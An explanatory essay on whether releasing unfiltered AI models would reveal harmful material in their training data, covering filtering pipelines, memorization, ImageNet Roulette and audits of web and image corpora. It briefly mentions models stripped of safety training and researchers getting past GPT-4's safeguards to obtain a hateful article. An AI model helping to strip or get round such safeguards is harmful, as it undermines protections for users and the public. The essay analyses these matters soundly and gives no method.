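# Whether unfiltered AI models expose the harmful content in their training data

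## What is an unfiltered model, and what could it expose?

A large language model is a program that produces text after training on a very large body of text, called the training corpus, most of which comes from the web. Image generators are trained on a corpus of pictures. The web includes hate speech, sexual abuse material, instructions for making weapons and people's private details, and any of these can end up in a corpus. Companies that offer chatbots therefore use safety training, which teaches a model to refuse or avoid harmful output. Many also run an output filter, a separate program that blocks answers without changing the model. "Unfiltered model" is a loose name for a model that lacks the safety training, the output filter, or both.

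Some people argue that developers should release such models, because the public could then see what harmful material went into them. Others answer that releasing them would do harm, or that a model's output is poor evidence about its data. Much of the disagreement depends on which steps in building a chatbot delete harmful content and which only hold it back. Following a single page through those steps is the easiest way to see the difference.

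In a hypothetical forum thread, users abuse an ethnic minority and link its members to crime, explain a coded insult that gets past moderators, and post the home address of a woman who objected. The harmful content in the thread is hate speech and private data.

### From the web to the chat window

The thread may never enter a corpus. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), most developers use a web crawl that overlaps at least partly with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Each monthly snapshot in the archive is a partial sample, collected by a crawler that starts from a list of addresses dating from 2008. Some developers also run their own crawlers. Anthropic's crawler does not access pages behind a password or sign-in, according to the company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, so it would not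 collect the thread from a members-only forum.

If a crawler does collect the page, developers may still remove it when they filter the data before training. This is the one step that can delete the page outright. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes it in unusual detail, since the Allen Institute for AI publishes the data and code of its Olmo models along with the models themselves. The developers began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots. A blocklist of words in web addresses, aimed at spam and adult sites, removed 2.3 billion of them, or 0.9%. Rules about length removed another 40%. After further rules about symbols, repetition, boilerplate and language, 38.7 billion documents remained, and removing duplicates cut these to 9.7 billion. About 3.15 billion web documents reached the final training mix.

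The blocklist filters by web address, so a hateful thread on a site with an innocuous name gets through. The team is more likely to remove the thread because it is too short, duplicated or badly written. A quality classifier (a small program that sorts text) scores every page, and the team favors pages with high scores. In one published illustration, the bottom 40% of pages disappear and the top 5% appear seven times each. An abusive thread probably scores low, but this procedure doesn't guarantee its removal. The team also sorts the remaining pages into 24 topics. One is "Adult Content", which suggests that the blocklist misses some of the pages it targets. The topic classifier itself found only 57.5% of the adult pages in a test sample.

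Other developers filter for other things. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) adds a classifier that checks the text itself for content the developers' policies prohibit, and this classifier could well catch the thread. The pipeline in *K2-V2* (2025) removes personal information, which might take out the woman's address but leave the insults. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two models whose weights anyone can download, describes a filter for harmful content, focused particularly on hazardous biological knowledge. That filter could easily miss a forum quarrel. So readers can infer little about any particular page just from knowing that a developer filtered its data.

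*Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes a case in between. The developers of a Portuguese model set aside documents with high toxicity scores and published them as a separate "excluded" part of the corpus, for research on toxicity. Anyone who searches the corpus can find these documents, but the developers pretrained the model only on the other part.

If the thread survives filtering, the model learns from it in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training procedure slightly adjusts the weights, the numbers that make up the model, to improve the prediction. The model doesn't store a copy of the page as a file. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights and was pretrained on about 5.5 trillion tokens, roughly 170 for every weight, which is far too much text to keep word for word. How much the model keeps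 of any one page varies a great deal.

Safety training comes later and uses different material. In the first stage of assistant training for the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 Think, about 86,000 of 2.25 million prompts (just under 4%) concerned safety, and another model, DeepSeek R1, supplied the answers to them. Nobody revisits or deletes the thread at this point. Safety training does change the same weights that the thread changed, so it might in principle erase some of what the model learned from it. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) lists what such training changes inside a model as an open question. For now, the safest description is that safety training keeps the thread's content from view and may or may not do more.

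Safety training also doesn't always produce a visible refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training method that focuses on the content of a model's answer, so that the model offers cautions, safe alternatives and whatever information it can safely give. A user who gets a helpful but slightly vague reply may not realize that safety training shaped it.

The last two steps don't change the model's weights. A system prompt is instructions that an operator places before every conversation. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and had room for improvement in some areas of child safety. It addressed most of this by rewriting the system prompt of its own chat site, and left the fix in training to future models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Opus 5, reports that the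 model handled harmful requests better with the chat site's system prompt than without one. Developers who connect to a model directly, without that prompt, therefore already see a slightly less guarded version. The output filter, which is the last step, can stop the woman's address from appearing on the screen, but the weights stay the same.

### Four things people call unfiltered

People use the word for at least four kinds of model, and they differ in how much of this process they undo.

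| Kind | Data filtering | Safety training | Output filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Still in effect | None as a separate stage | None, unless a host adds one |
| Helpful-only model | Still in effect | Left out or overridden by the developer | Normally none |
| Stripped model | Still in effect | Given, then overridden | None, unless a host adds one |
| Model with its output filter off | Still in effect | Still in effect | Off |

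The data filtering column is the same in every row. If a classifier deleted the thread before pretraining, none of these models learned from it, and removing safeguards cannot restore it. A developer would have to train a new model on the raw crawl to show the public everything a crawler collected.

A base model is a model after pretraining and before any training to act as an assistant. It continues text instead of answering questions. Given the first lines of a forum quarrel, it writes more of the quarrel. Base models are only partly a concentrated form of the raw web, though people often treat them that way. Olmo 3 Base, for example, also went through "midtraining", a shorter stage on 100 billion selected tokens. Ettinger and colleagues included 1.1 billion tokens from an instruction dataset called Tülu 3 in that stage, and they also took their later safety prompts from the Tülu 3 project.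 If Olmo 3 Base politely declines a request, it may have learned to do so from that instruction data.

Developers train a helpful-only model to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. They use such models for internal tests, because a refusal would hide what a model can do. Anthropic says the helpful-only version of Opus 5 "does not include any safeguards", which refers to safeguards on the model's behavior. Anthropic also filtered the training data, which affected every version of the model.

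A stripped model is one that someone altered after its safety training so that it no longer refuses. This is mostly a concern with downloadable weights, because the developer cannot recall them after release. The line between stripped and helpful-only models is blurry. OpenAI makes helpful-only versions of its models by training them further after safety training, so they are altered like stripped models, but by their own developer. In both cases the extra training also influences the output, so a blunt answer may come from that last stage and not from anything on the web.

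To estimate what a determined attacker could do with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI built a version that no longer refused requests, which it did not release. For the biology tests, it also trained that version to browse the web and added data from human experts. A dangerous answer could therefore have come from the original training data, a live web page or the experts' data, and no one could tell which from the answer alone.

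The fourth kind keeps its safety training but runs without a separate filtering program. The clearest example is Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5. Fable 5 is for general use, and when its classifiers detect certain topics in cybersecurity or biology, an older model answers instead. Mythos 5 runs with the relevant safeguards lifted, for a small group of vetted partners. Anthropic trained both as assistants, so Mythos 5 is very different from a base model. Downloadable models are similar, since they usually come without a separate filter. OpenAI warns that developers who use gpt-oss may need to add their own safeguards to match the protections around OpenAI's hosted products. A newly downloaded copy of gpt-oss is unfiltered in the sense that it has no output filter, but it still refuses many requests.

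### What a page leaves in a model

Whether any of these models could expose the thread depends on what the model retained from it. One possibility is memorized text, a passage the model can reproduce word for word or nearly so. The line with the woman's address is a candidate, especially if other people copied it. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which describes a corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text, reports that near-copies of documents were removed partly because heavy duplication increases memorization. Such cleaning can miss short passages. The Olmo 3 team removed whole-page copies and repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, but an address is much shorter than that. If fifty otherwise different threads quoted it, it could remain in all fifty.

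General knowledge is a different kind of trace. The model may learn what the coded insult means from this thread and many others, and it can then explain the insult in wording that appears on no page. A model may also put together dangerous instructions from textbooks and articles that are each harmless. Knowledge of this kind shows that the corpus covered a topic, but it does not identify a page or show that any page was harmful.

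The thread can also leave a trace in a model's tone or associations. After training on enough similar pages, a model may become slightly more likely to follow a mention of the minority with a word about crime, or to produce hostile text when a prompt looks like a forum argument. This trace is the most diffuse, because one thread contributes almost nothing to it and thousands of ordinary-looking pages may contribute as much. It may also matter most to people who worry about bias, and a list of banned words would not detect it.

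### Three claims that are easy to run together

The argument that releasing an unfiltered model exposes harmful training data depends on three claims. The training corpus must contain harmful content, the trained model must retain it, and the model's unfiltered output must reveal it. A model may not retain the harmful content it was trained on, and its output may not reveal what it does retain.

Suppose the thread is in the training mix, once, among three billion other web documents. The claim about the corpus is true. The model may still have kept nothing of it that any test could detect, in which case the claim about persistence is false. (The excluded part of the Tucano 2 corpus looks like a simpler example, but on a strict definition those pages belong to the published corpus and not to the text the model learned from.)

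Suppose the model memorized the woman's address. A tester who asks a base model where she lives may still get an unrelated continuation, because the model would produce the address only after words close to those that preceded it in the thread. If the thread instead left a tendency to produce abuse, the tester may see plenty of abuse and still learn nothing about this thread, since the same abuse would be consistent with thousands of others.

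A model may also invent an address that looks right. When OpenAI asked gpt-oss-120b about publicly known facts about people, without web access, the model answered about 30% of the questions correctly and 49% incorrectly. The model had its safety training and the facts were public, so these figures don't apply directly to private data in an unfiltered model. But they show that a confidently stated detail about a real person is weak evidence that the detail was in the training data.

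This matters because the public would have to infer the corpus from the model's output, whereas a developer can start from the corpus and check what the model kept and what it outputs. Even if harmful training content sometimes surfaces, people who have only the model need some way to tell it apart from text that the model invented, pieced together from harmless sources or picked up in later training.

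## Why do some people want the public to see unfiltered models?

In 2023 Ivan Toth-Rohonyi, a Harvard undergraduate studying sociology and computer science, proposed that OpenAI publish a version of ChatGPT with its biases visible. He made the proposal in *ChatGPT Needs a ‘Problematic’ Mode*, a short opinion piece in The Harvard Crimson. He focused on hate speech and the prejudices a model might learn from it, and hardly discussed private data or dangerous instructions.

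### A "problematic" mode for ChatGPT

ChatGPT had written code whose result was that the lives of male African-American children shouldn't be saved, and it had suggested torturing people from Iraq or Syria. It refused such requests by the time Toth-Rohonyi wrote, but he thought the refusals made things worse in one respect, because the public could no longer see the problem.

Toth-Rohonyi argues that ChatGPT learned from text gathered all over the internet, which is full of hate speech and extremism, and that a program that predicts text is likely to pick up the prejudices in it. This is plausible, although he doesn't show how much hateful text remained after OpenAI's filtering. He also suggests that bias could come from the people who built the system, who he supposes are mostly college-educated white men. This complicates his case, because a prejudiced answer might then reflect the developers'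 choices rather than the web.

He then claims that guardrails hide bias without fixing it. A user would see the same refusal whether OpenAI had removed the bias or left it in place, so he is right that outsiders couldn't judge how far the company had succeeded. He also says that a fair amount of bias probably remains. That is a guess, but OpenAI gave it some support when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The company acknowledged "various biases" in the model's outputs that it was still working to correct, as Gizmodo reported at the time.

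The argument is urgent because of a third premise, that hidden bias affects everyday work. Toth-Rohonyi worried about this because students were using ChatGPT for everything from trivial emails to hard math problems. But if bias does affect this work, testers can measure it there, so the same premise weakens the case for a special mode. They could ask the ordinary, guarded ChatGPT for several hundred reference letters, change only the names, and compare the results. A defender could reply that the effects may be small and scattered, and that a mode that showed bias openly would tell testers where to look. That seems right to me only as a reason to give testers such a mode, and it is a weaker reason to give it to everyone.

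Toth-Rohonyi accepts that an openly biased chatbot could encourage extremists or reach children, and treats this as a trade-off. He argues that extremists already find validation online, whereas the public has no other way to learn how biased ChatGPT is. He expects a review of the training data to take a long time. In the meantime, he thinks a visible record of the bias would help OpenAI remove it and help users decide how much to trust ChatGPT.

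He also says the mode would carry warnings and still block explicit hate, calls for violence and advice on committing crimes. These limits make the proposal safer but less revealing. The mode would be a product with weaker safeguards, and OpenAI would decide which prejudices to let through. The argument begins with explicit hate speech, but the mode would block it, so a user who saw no slurs could conclude nothing about the corpus. At best the mode would show subtler associations, such as a tendency to link some groups with crime.

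At one point Toth-Rohonyi writes that users should be able to choose between levels of moderation. This resembles a separate argument for uncensored models, based on free speech or user choice, that adults should be free to use a model that doesn't refuse them. But giving users a choice is different from exposing what is in the training data. A model that never refused a request would provide that choice, yet it would expose almost nothing if it had been trained on a carefully cleaned corpus. Someone who wanted only exposure would be satisfied if the corpus were published, even though users would get no new model. Toth-Rohonyi wants choice mainly as a means to exposure, so his argument, unlike the one from free speech, fails if the outputs turn out to be poor evidence of what is in the training data.

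### The argument from secrecy

Toth-Rohonyi expected a review of the training data to be slow, but outsiders could not even begin one for GPT-4. In its 98-page paper on the model, OpenAI gave no details of how it had built the dataset, citing competition and safety.

Ben Schmidt, a former history professor working at the data-analysis company Nomic, objected on the day of the release. In *Calling it shut on OpenAI* (2023), he argued that people need to know what biases a model has learned from its data to reduce its harms or decide where not to use it. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, made a similar complaint in posts that Gizmodo quoted. She wanted thorough documentation of both the dataset and the trained model.

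Neither of them asked for a model without safety training. People who do want one take that complaint further. They argue that if a developer will not show its data, the model is the only evidence outsiders have, so outsiders should at least see it without its guardrails.

"Only" is too strong, as Schmidt's own thread shows. OpenAI chose the web pages for GPT-2, an earlier model, by the votes they received on the discussion site Reddit. Other people rebuilt that collection from public sources, and when Nomic mapped the copy, Schmidt easily found awful material in it. OpenAI later used the original collection as a standard for selecting Common Crawl pages for GPT-3. Outsiders could therefore learn a lot about the kind of page this method lets in without questioning any model, though they couldn't learn which of those pages OpenAI then removed.

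A model might help fill this gap because it learned from the pages OpenAI actually used, but its output may not show which pages it learned something from. Soon after the release, according to Gizmodo, security researchers got past GPT-4's safeguards and obtained an article attacking LGBTQ people in coded language, the kind of output an unfiltered model might produce. They had no way to tell whether GPT-4 had learned the coded language from hateful pages, from journalism about such pages, or from both.

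The argument also depends on a company agreeing to release an unfiltered model when it refuses to disclose its training data. Schmidt suspected that OpenAI kept quiet about its data partly to avoid copyright lawsuits. A company with that worry has little reason to release a model that might reproduce its sources. A company worried about competitors might conceivably release the model and still keep the data secret, since a detailed account of the data would help a rival more than an unfiltered version of an existing product would.

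Disclosure has mostly got worse since then. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which university researchers compile, scores AI companies on 100 questions about what they make public. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just over 40 in 2025, and that training data is among the subjects companies disclose least about. The average fell partly because the researchers made the test harder by rewriting many of the questions, and scored several companies for the first time. But most companies scored in both years also dropped, OpenAI by 14 points and Meta by 29.

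Companies that let anyone download their models are not necessarily open about their data. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all allow downloads but averaged 30. IBM scored 95, so a company can evidently disclose a great deal and stay in business. Of the 100 questions, 20 concern data, but none covers how much hate speech or other harmful content the corpus contains. A company could fully describe its sources, languages and processing methods and leave that out. One question covers whether a third party has direct access to the data, which would let someone outside the company check.

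The secrecy that Schmidt and Bender complained about still appears common in 2026 among the companies whose models people use most, though the evidence is secondhand. The vendor blog Secure Privacy cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index Report as finding that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing the composition of the training data for several of their largest systems. New disclosure laws may change this, but for now the Allen Institute's fully published Olmo data remains unusual.

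### ImageNet Roulette

In 2019 the artist Trevor Paglen and the researcher Kate Crawford used a model to show the public what was in a training dataset. Within days, its owners announced a large clean-up. Their project looks like a precedent for exposing training data through a model's output.

The data came from ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million pictures that researchers at Princeton and Stanford introduced in 2009. Its creators took their categories from WordNet, a database of English words that psychologists and linguists began building in the 1980s. They searched the web for pictures to match each category and paid online workers to confirm the matches. ImageNet became one of the most important resources in computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images.

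ImageNet had nearly 22,000 categories, 2,832 of them for people. Some were harmless, such as "scuba diver" and "welder", but others were insults, slurs or judgments that nobody could make from a photograph. Crawford and Paglen's *Excavating AI* describes a child in sunglasses labeled a "failure, loser" and a woman asleep on a plane labeled a "snob". In 2009, ImageNet's creators dropped the categories that WordNet marked as offensive or derogatory, but many other offensive ones remained.

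Crawford and Paglen trained an image classifier, a program that assigns labels to pictures, on only these people categories. They removed proper nouns and put the result online as ImageNet Roulette. When a user uploaded a photo, a face detector sent any faces it found to the classifier, and the app returned the photo with a box around each face and a label. If it found no face, the app labeled the whole scene. The BBC's *'Racist' AI art warns against bad training data* instead describes the app as matching a selfie to similar pictures and showing their most popular tag. The makers' own description, in which a trained model predicted labels for new photos, is the better guide.

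The app went viral that September. Barber (2019), in *The Viral App That Labels You Isn't Quite What You Think*, reports that it labeled him a nobody and a "psycholinguist", and labeled other people debtors or rape suspects. Smithsonian magazine's *Art Project Shows Racial Biases in Artificial Intelligence System* reports that Tabong Kima, a 24-year-old African-American man, uploaded a picture of himself and a friend and got the label "wrongdoer, offender". The app gave some users racial slurs. People also noticed that it often labeled white users by occupation and users with darker skin only by race. One man tried several photos in different clothes and settings, and the app labeled him "black" every time.

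On September 17 the ImageNet team announced plans to remove the 1,593 of its 2,832 people categories that it had identified as unsafe (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019, *Towards Fairer Datasets*). It would also remove 600,040 images, about half of all the pictures in the people categories. Twelve graduate students had judged the categories, marking one as unsafe if it was offensive in itself, like a slur, or if it could offend when misapplied, like a label for someone's religion or sexual orientation. Ruiz (2019), in *Leading online database to remove 600,000 images*, reports 438 offensive categories and 1,155 sensitive ones.

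The team's proposals also addressed words that weren't offensive. In their technical paper, Yang and colleagues found that only 158 of the remaining 1,239 categories could be recognized visually. A photograph can't show whether someone is a philanthropist, for example. The team recommended that people training image-recognition models use only those 158.

Crawford and Paglen said the app had achieved its aims and took it offline on September 27. Ruiz's headline places the removal "after art project reveals its racist bias". That matches the order of the announcements, but readers could easily take it to mean that the project caused the removal.

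### How far the precedent holds

The ImageNet team had started its project a year earlier, on September 1, 2018. It says it disabled downloads of the full dataset in January 2019, leaving only a small, commonly used subset, and submitted its report for peer review in August. Crawford and Paglen's essay confirms part of this, because they noticed pictures of people disappearing that January. The team therefore had all or most of its list of unsafe categories before the app went viral. It doesn't mention the artwork in its announcement, and it describes the research as "initiated, conceptualized, and executed solely by the above authors".

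The dataset had been public for ten years, so nobody needed the app to find the offensive labels. Crawford and Paglen found them by looking through the dataset as part of a study, begun in 2017, of hundreds of training sets, according to Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset*. They then built the app to show other people what they had found.

In *ImageNet Roulette*, Paglen says the project let the training set "speak for itself". This is close to true for the labels, because the classifier could only choose from a fixed list of 2,395 categories, all from ImageNet. Any slur it returned had to be in the dataset. That inference made ImageNet Roulette convincing, but it doesn't work for chatbots like ChatGPT, which compose their own wording instead of choosing from a fixed list.

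Even with ImageNet, Kima's result proved only that the dataset had a category for wrongdoers, not why the classifier put him in it. The pictures in that category may have included many Black men, or the classifier may have responded to the lighting or his pose.

The app was also unlike the systems people were using. Crawford and Paglen had trained it on ImageNet's people categories, the part of the dataset that researchers used least. Barber points out that most researchers and companies relied on models trained on a smaller subset of 1,000 categories, only three of which are for people: scuba diver, groom and baseball player. Alexander Wong, a computer scientist who had studied bias in ImageNet, told Barber that about 15% of the pictures outside the people categories contain people. A model could learn from these pictures to associate Black people with basketball or computers with young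 white men. Barber thinks widely used models are more likely to contain such biases than anything from the people categories, and an app trained only on the people categories could not have exposed them.

The pattern by skin color is the best evidence that running a model added something. Anyone could read the list of categories, but no one could tell from it which labels a trained classifier would give to which people. Users found that out by uploading their photos. The evidence is anecdotal, since people share striking results more readily than dull ones and none of these accounts gives a rate. It also concerns only one model, and a test on a balanced set of photos would have measured that model's behavior better. Still, the public did discover something real about what can happen when someone trains a model on such data.

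The artwork also drew attention to the labels. They had been on the internet for a decade but became news within a week, and people learned what it was like to have their own faces classified this way. The artwork may also have affected the timing of ImageNet's announcement, which came five days after Crawford and Paglen opened an exhibition on training images in Milan. Until then the team had said so little that Chris Dulhanty, a graduate student who asked for the data earlier that year and got no reply, assumed the website had technical problems. It is harder to know whether the artists influenced the clean-up earlier, but the two groups had some contact, since the artists thank Olga Russakovsky, a member of the ImageNet team, in their essay.

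Crawford and Paglen welcomed the team's recognition of the problem but had misgivings about the removal, because people had already downloaded the pictures many times and used them to build other systems. With the originals offline, researchers would find it harder to trace a bias in one of those systems back to its source. They had made their own backup before most of the deletions. In their essay, they call for ways to let future researchers study such datasets without repeating the harm. Like Schmidt and Bender, they are asking for access to the data.

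## What harmful content has been found by examining the data directly?

Outsiders can already examine some training corpora directly, because Common Crawl and several large collections that developers built from it are public. Researchers who searched them found plenty of harmful content. Their estimates of the amount can differ by a factor of twenty, mostly because the researchers counted different things.

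### Hate speech and sexual content on the web

In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) made one of the early measurements of harmful content in Common Crawl. The snapshot from late 2020 held 2.6 billion pages, too many for their hardware, so they drew a random 1% of its files and filtered the pages by language, which left 5.8 million.

A keyword list flagged 6.4% of pages as containing hate speech, counting only pages with at least three of its terms. Two classifiers trained on labeled examples, DELIMIT and HateSonar, flagged 5.2% and 4.0%. DELIMIT's examples were social media posts.

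These totals don't necessarily confirm one another, because the methods often flagged different pages. The keyword list picked up slurs. HateSonar also caught debates about racial supremacy, and many of DELIMIT's hits were pornographic pages that mentioned violence against ethnic groups. Luccioni and Viviano read samples of the flagged pages but didn't report what share were hateful. The totals also depend heavily on the cutoff. The keyword list would have flagged 17.8% of pages if it had required one term instead of three, and 1.2% if it had required ten. For sexual content, a similar list flagged 2.4% of pages at one term and 0.7% at ten.

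They also tested a common quality filter, which scores pages by how closely their language resembles that of a source such as Wikipedia. Only 0.4% of the best-scoring third of pages had three or more sexual terms, compared with 3.1% of the worst third. But the filter did almost nothing to screen out hate speech, which DELIMIT flagged in 5.8% of the best third and 5.7% of the worst.

Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, got a far lower figure for hate. They had GPT-4 Omni, an OpenAI model, label three million pages: a million each from Common Crawl and from C4 and FineWeb, two cleaned corpora built from it. The model had to judge intent. A page that promoted harm counted as "toxic", while a news report or medical article on the same subject counted as "topical". These are the shares of pages it labeled toxic:

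| Corpus | Hate and violence | Ideological harm | Sexual | Illegal activities | Self-inflicted harm | Any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 0.2% | 0.2% | 2.2% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| C4 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| FineWeb | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 3.9% |

"Ideological harm" covers misinformation and political radicalization. The illegal activities include hacking and smuggling, but no column covers only instructions for making weapons, so the table provides little information about the most dangerous kind of text.

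Estimates of hate speech in Common Crawl fell from 4–6% in 2021 to 0.2% in 2025. I think different definitions explain most of the drop, though the web may also have changed. The older tools had no separate category for pages that only discuss or report hate. GPT-4 Omni, which was used for the 2025 estimate, put another 1.2% of Common Crawl in such a category for hate and violence. It also caught only 61% of the hateful or violent pages in a test set labeled by two experts, but if it missed the same share of such pages in the whole sample, the true rate would still be only about 0.3%.

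Even the low figure means two million hateful or violent pages in every billion. The raw crawl therefore contains hate speech under either definition, and so do FineWeb and C4, which developers have already cleaned. FineWeb even has a higher rate of content about self-inflicted harm than the raw crawl, possibly because quality filters remove shopping pages and keep articles, including harmful ones. Most of the content in that category concerns extreme dieting and suicidal thoughts.

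### What word lists remove and what they leave

C4's developers dropped every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine's autocomplete clean. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without this filter and found that the list had removed about 30 million of 395 million pages.

Much of what the list removed was harmless. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual, and others concerned medicine, science, law or politics. The list also removed 42% of the pages that a dialect classifier labelled as African American English, compared with 6.2% of those it labelled as White-aligned English.

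Dodge and colleagues didn't estimate how much harmful text remained in C4, but *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) did, as part of a study of ten complete corpora. It found toxic language in 0.01% of C4's pages using a word list and in 5.75% using a classifier. The first figure is low because C4 had already been filtered with a similar list. The second probably includes both abuse in ordinary words, like the coded insult in the hypothetical forum thread, and pages the classifier flagged by mistake. Elazar and colleagues don't report how much there is of each.

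A document counted as toxic if the classifier flagged any sentence in it, so longer documents had more chances to be flagged. Length may also help explain why peS2o, a collection of academic papers, had the highest share of documents flagged by the word list among the ten datasets, at about 17%. Its typical document is twenty times as long as C4's. OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, had the highest share flagged by the classifier, at 16.5%.

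Meta used a different rule to measure toxicity in the training data for its Llama 2 models. According to *Dolma* (2024), a paper on an open corpus that also reviews what other developers disclosed, Meta scored each line of a document and averaged the scores. A long page with one toxic line would count as toxic under the rule Elazar and colleagues used, but that line would barely raise the page's score under Meta's. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta deliberately left toxic text in the pretraining data because it expected the models to generalize better, so the developer itself confirms that the data contained harmful content.

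Developers sometimes label suspect pages instead of removing them because word and site lists are imprecise. *GlotCC* (2024), a corpus for minority languages, marks pages from a list of 3.5 million adult sites but lets users decide whether to remove them, mainly because the list wrongly includes some sites.

### Private data

Elazar and colleagues also counted email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices on the internet. They searched for text in the right format and checked up to 100 matches of each kind per corpus by hand. The largest web corpus in the study, mC4-en, contained an estimated 201 million email addresses and 4 billion phone numbers. C4 contained an estimated 7.6 million email addresses and 19.7 million phone numbers.

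These numbers are already adjusted for false matches, which sometimes far outnumbered real ones. In The Stack, a corpus of computer code, the search found 505 million "phone numbers", but only 9% of those checked were real. Elsewhere, it wrongly matched property listings and product codes. A real match could also belong to a government office and so identify no one.

The search missed other private data. It would not have counted the woman's home address in the forum thread, for example, because addresses have no fixed format. Elazar and colleagues say they found only a small part of the personal information in these corpora, and they couldn't estimate how much they missed.

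### Abuse images in LAION-5B and at Amazon

Image datasets have had similar problems with their labels. In *Large Image Datasets: A Pyrrhic Win for Computer Vision?* (2020), Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane reported that 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection from MIT, used racist and misogynistic slurs as labels. Like ImageNet, it took its labels from WordNet. MIT withdrew the dataset.

The most serious finding concerns LAION-5B, a public dataset of links and captions for more than five billion web images, used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 a team led by David Thiel at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material. The observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports hundreds of known images. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B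 AI training dataset* (2023) reports more than 1,000 and adds that the team checked only a subset of the files, so there were probably many more.

The team identified the images by hashing, which computes a short code, called a hash, from each file. Child-protection organizations keep databases of hashes of known abuse images, so a researcher can check a picture against them without looking at it. Some kinds of hash still match after someone resizes or slightly edits a picture, though this tolerance can also produce false matches. Hashing can't find abuse images whose hashes aren't in a database.

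Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had abuse images, unless they took "extraordinary measures" to avoid it. The dataset itself contains only links, so he was referring to people who had downloaded the pictures. The finding shows that abuse images were in the pool that developers drew from. It doesn't show which of them any given model learned from, because some links stop working and developers may filter what they download.

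Fortune (2023) reported that Thiel also urged anyone who had built a training set from LAION-5B to delete it or have it cleaned, and called on platforms to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion. LAION, the nonprofit behind the dataset, took LAION-5B offline. It then compared the dataset with lists from child-protection groups, removed 2,236 links, and released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024.

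Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) reports that Amazon sent hundreds of thousands of reports of suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such tips, in 2025. All of the material came from data Amazon had gathered for its AI models, and Amazon removed it before training. According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, the center received more than a million AI-related reports that year, the "vast majority" of them from Amazon. The center called Amazon's reports "inactionable", and Amazon said it couldn't provide further details about the material's origin.

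Amazon's 380,000 reports from the first half of 2025 were all matches to known images of real victims, according to a post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. They made up at least 78% of the reports labeled "Generative AI". For months, many readers had mistaken that label for evidence of large numbers of AI-generated images.

The reports count suspected images, not confirmed ones, and may include many false positives because Amazon says it prefers to report too much, according to NewsX. Nearly all of the suspected material came from outside sources such as public web pages. Other companies that collect pictures from the web could easily pick up the same material, and would have no reason to know unless they scanned for it.

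### When a small error rate swamps a rare category

A thousand images among five billion is one in five million. Even a very good classifier would be nearly useless on its own for finding images that rare.

Suppose a corpus has a billion documents and 10,000 of them contain detailed instructions for some weapon. A classifier catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 9,900 dangerous documents and almost 10 million harmless ones, so only about one flagged document in a thousand is dangerous. An auditor who reported the raw result would say that 1% of the corpus contains weapons instructions, when the true figure is 0.001%.

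The general formula is

share of flags that are correct = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the share of documents that are harmful, *r* is the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* is the share of harmless documents that it wrongly flags. If 4% of the documents were harmful, the same classifier would be right about 80% of the time. To be right even half the time about the weapons documents, it would need to flag only one harmless document in 100,000.

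This also makes published accuracy figures hard to use. In Mendu and colleagues' test, 87% of the pages that GPT-4 Omni labeled toxic were toxic. But the test set had only 491 pages, perhaps a third of them toxic, and by a rough calculation the model wrongly flagged about one in twenty of the others. At that rate, wrongly flagged pages alone would make up nearly 5% of Common Crawl, more than the 4.1% that the model flagged in total. The model must therefore wrongly flag a smaller share of ordinary web pages than of the test pages, which included many borderline cases, but the test doesn't show how much smaller.

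The remedy is to read a random sample of the flagged pages, as Elazar and colleagues did with phone numbers. In the weapons example, a reader would have to go through about a thousand pages to find one real case, so a stricter second test would be needed first to narrow down the flagged pages.

### Searching for a phrase and tracing an output

People who know what harmful content they are looking for can search the data for exact words. A search index lists every word along with the documents and positions where it occurs, so a program can find a phrase without rereading the corpus. In *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) built an index for about 1.5 terabytes of German, French, Italian and Swiss German web text that a Swiss project had selected for training a language model. Most searches took a fraction of a second, but those that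 allowed for misspellings took longer, about 3.5 seconds on average in German.

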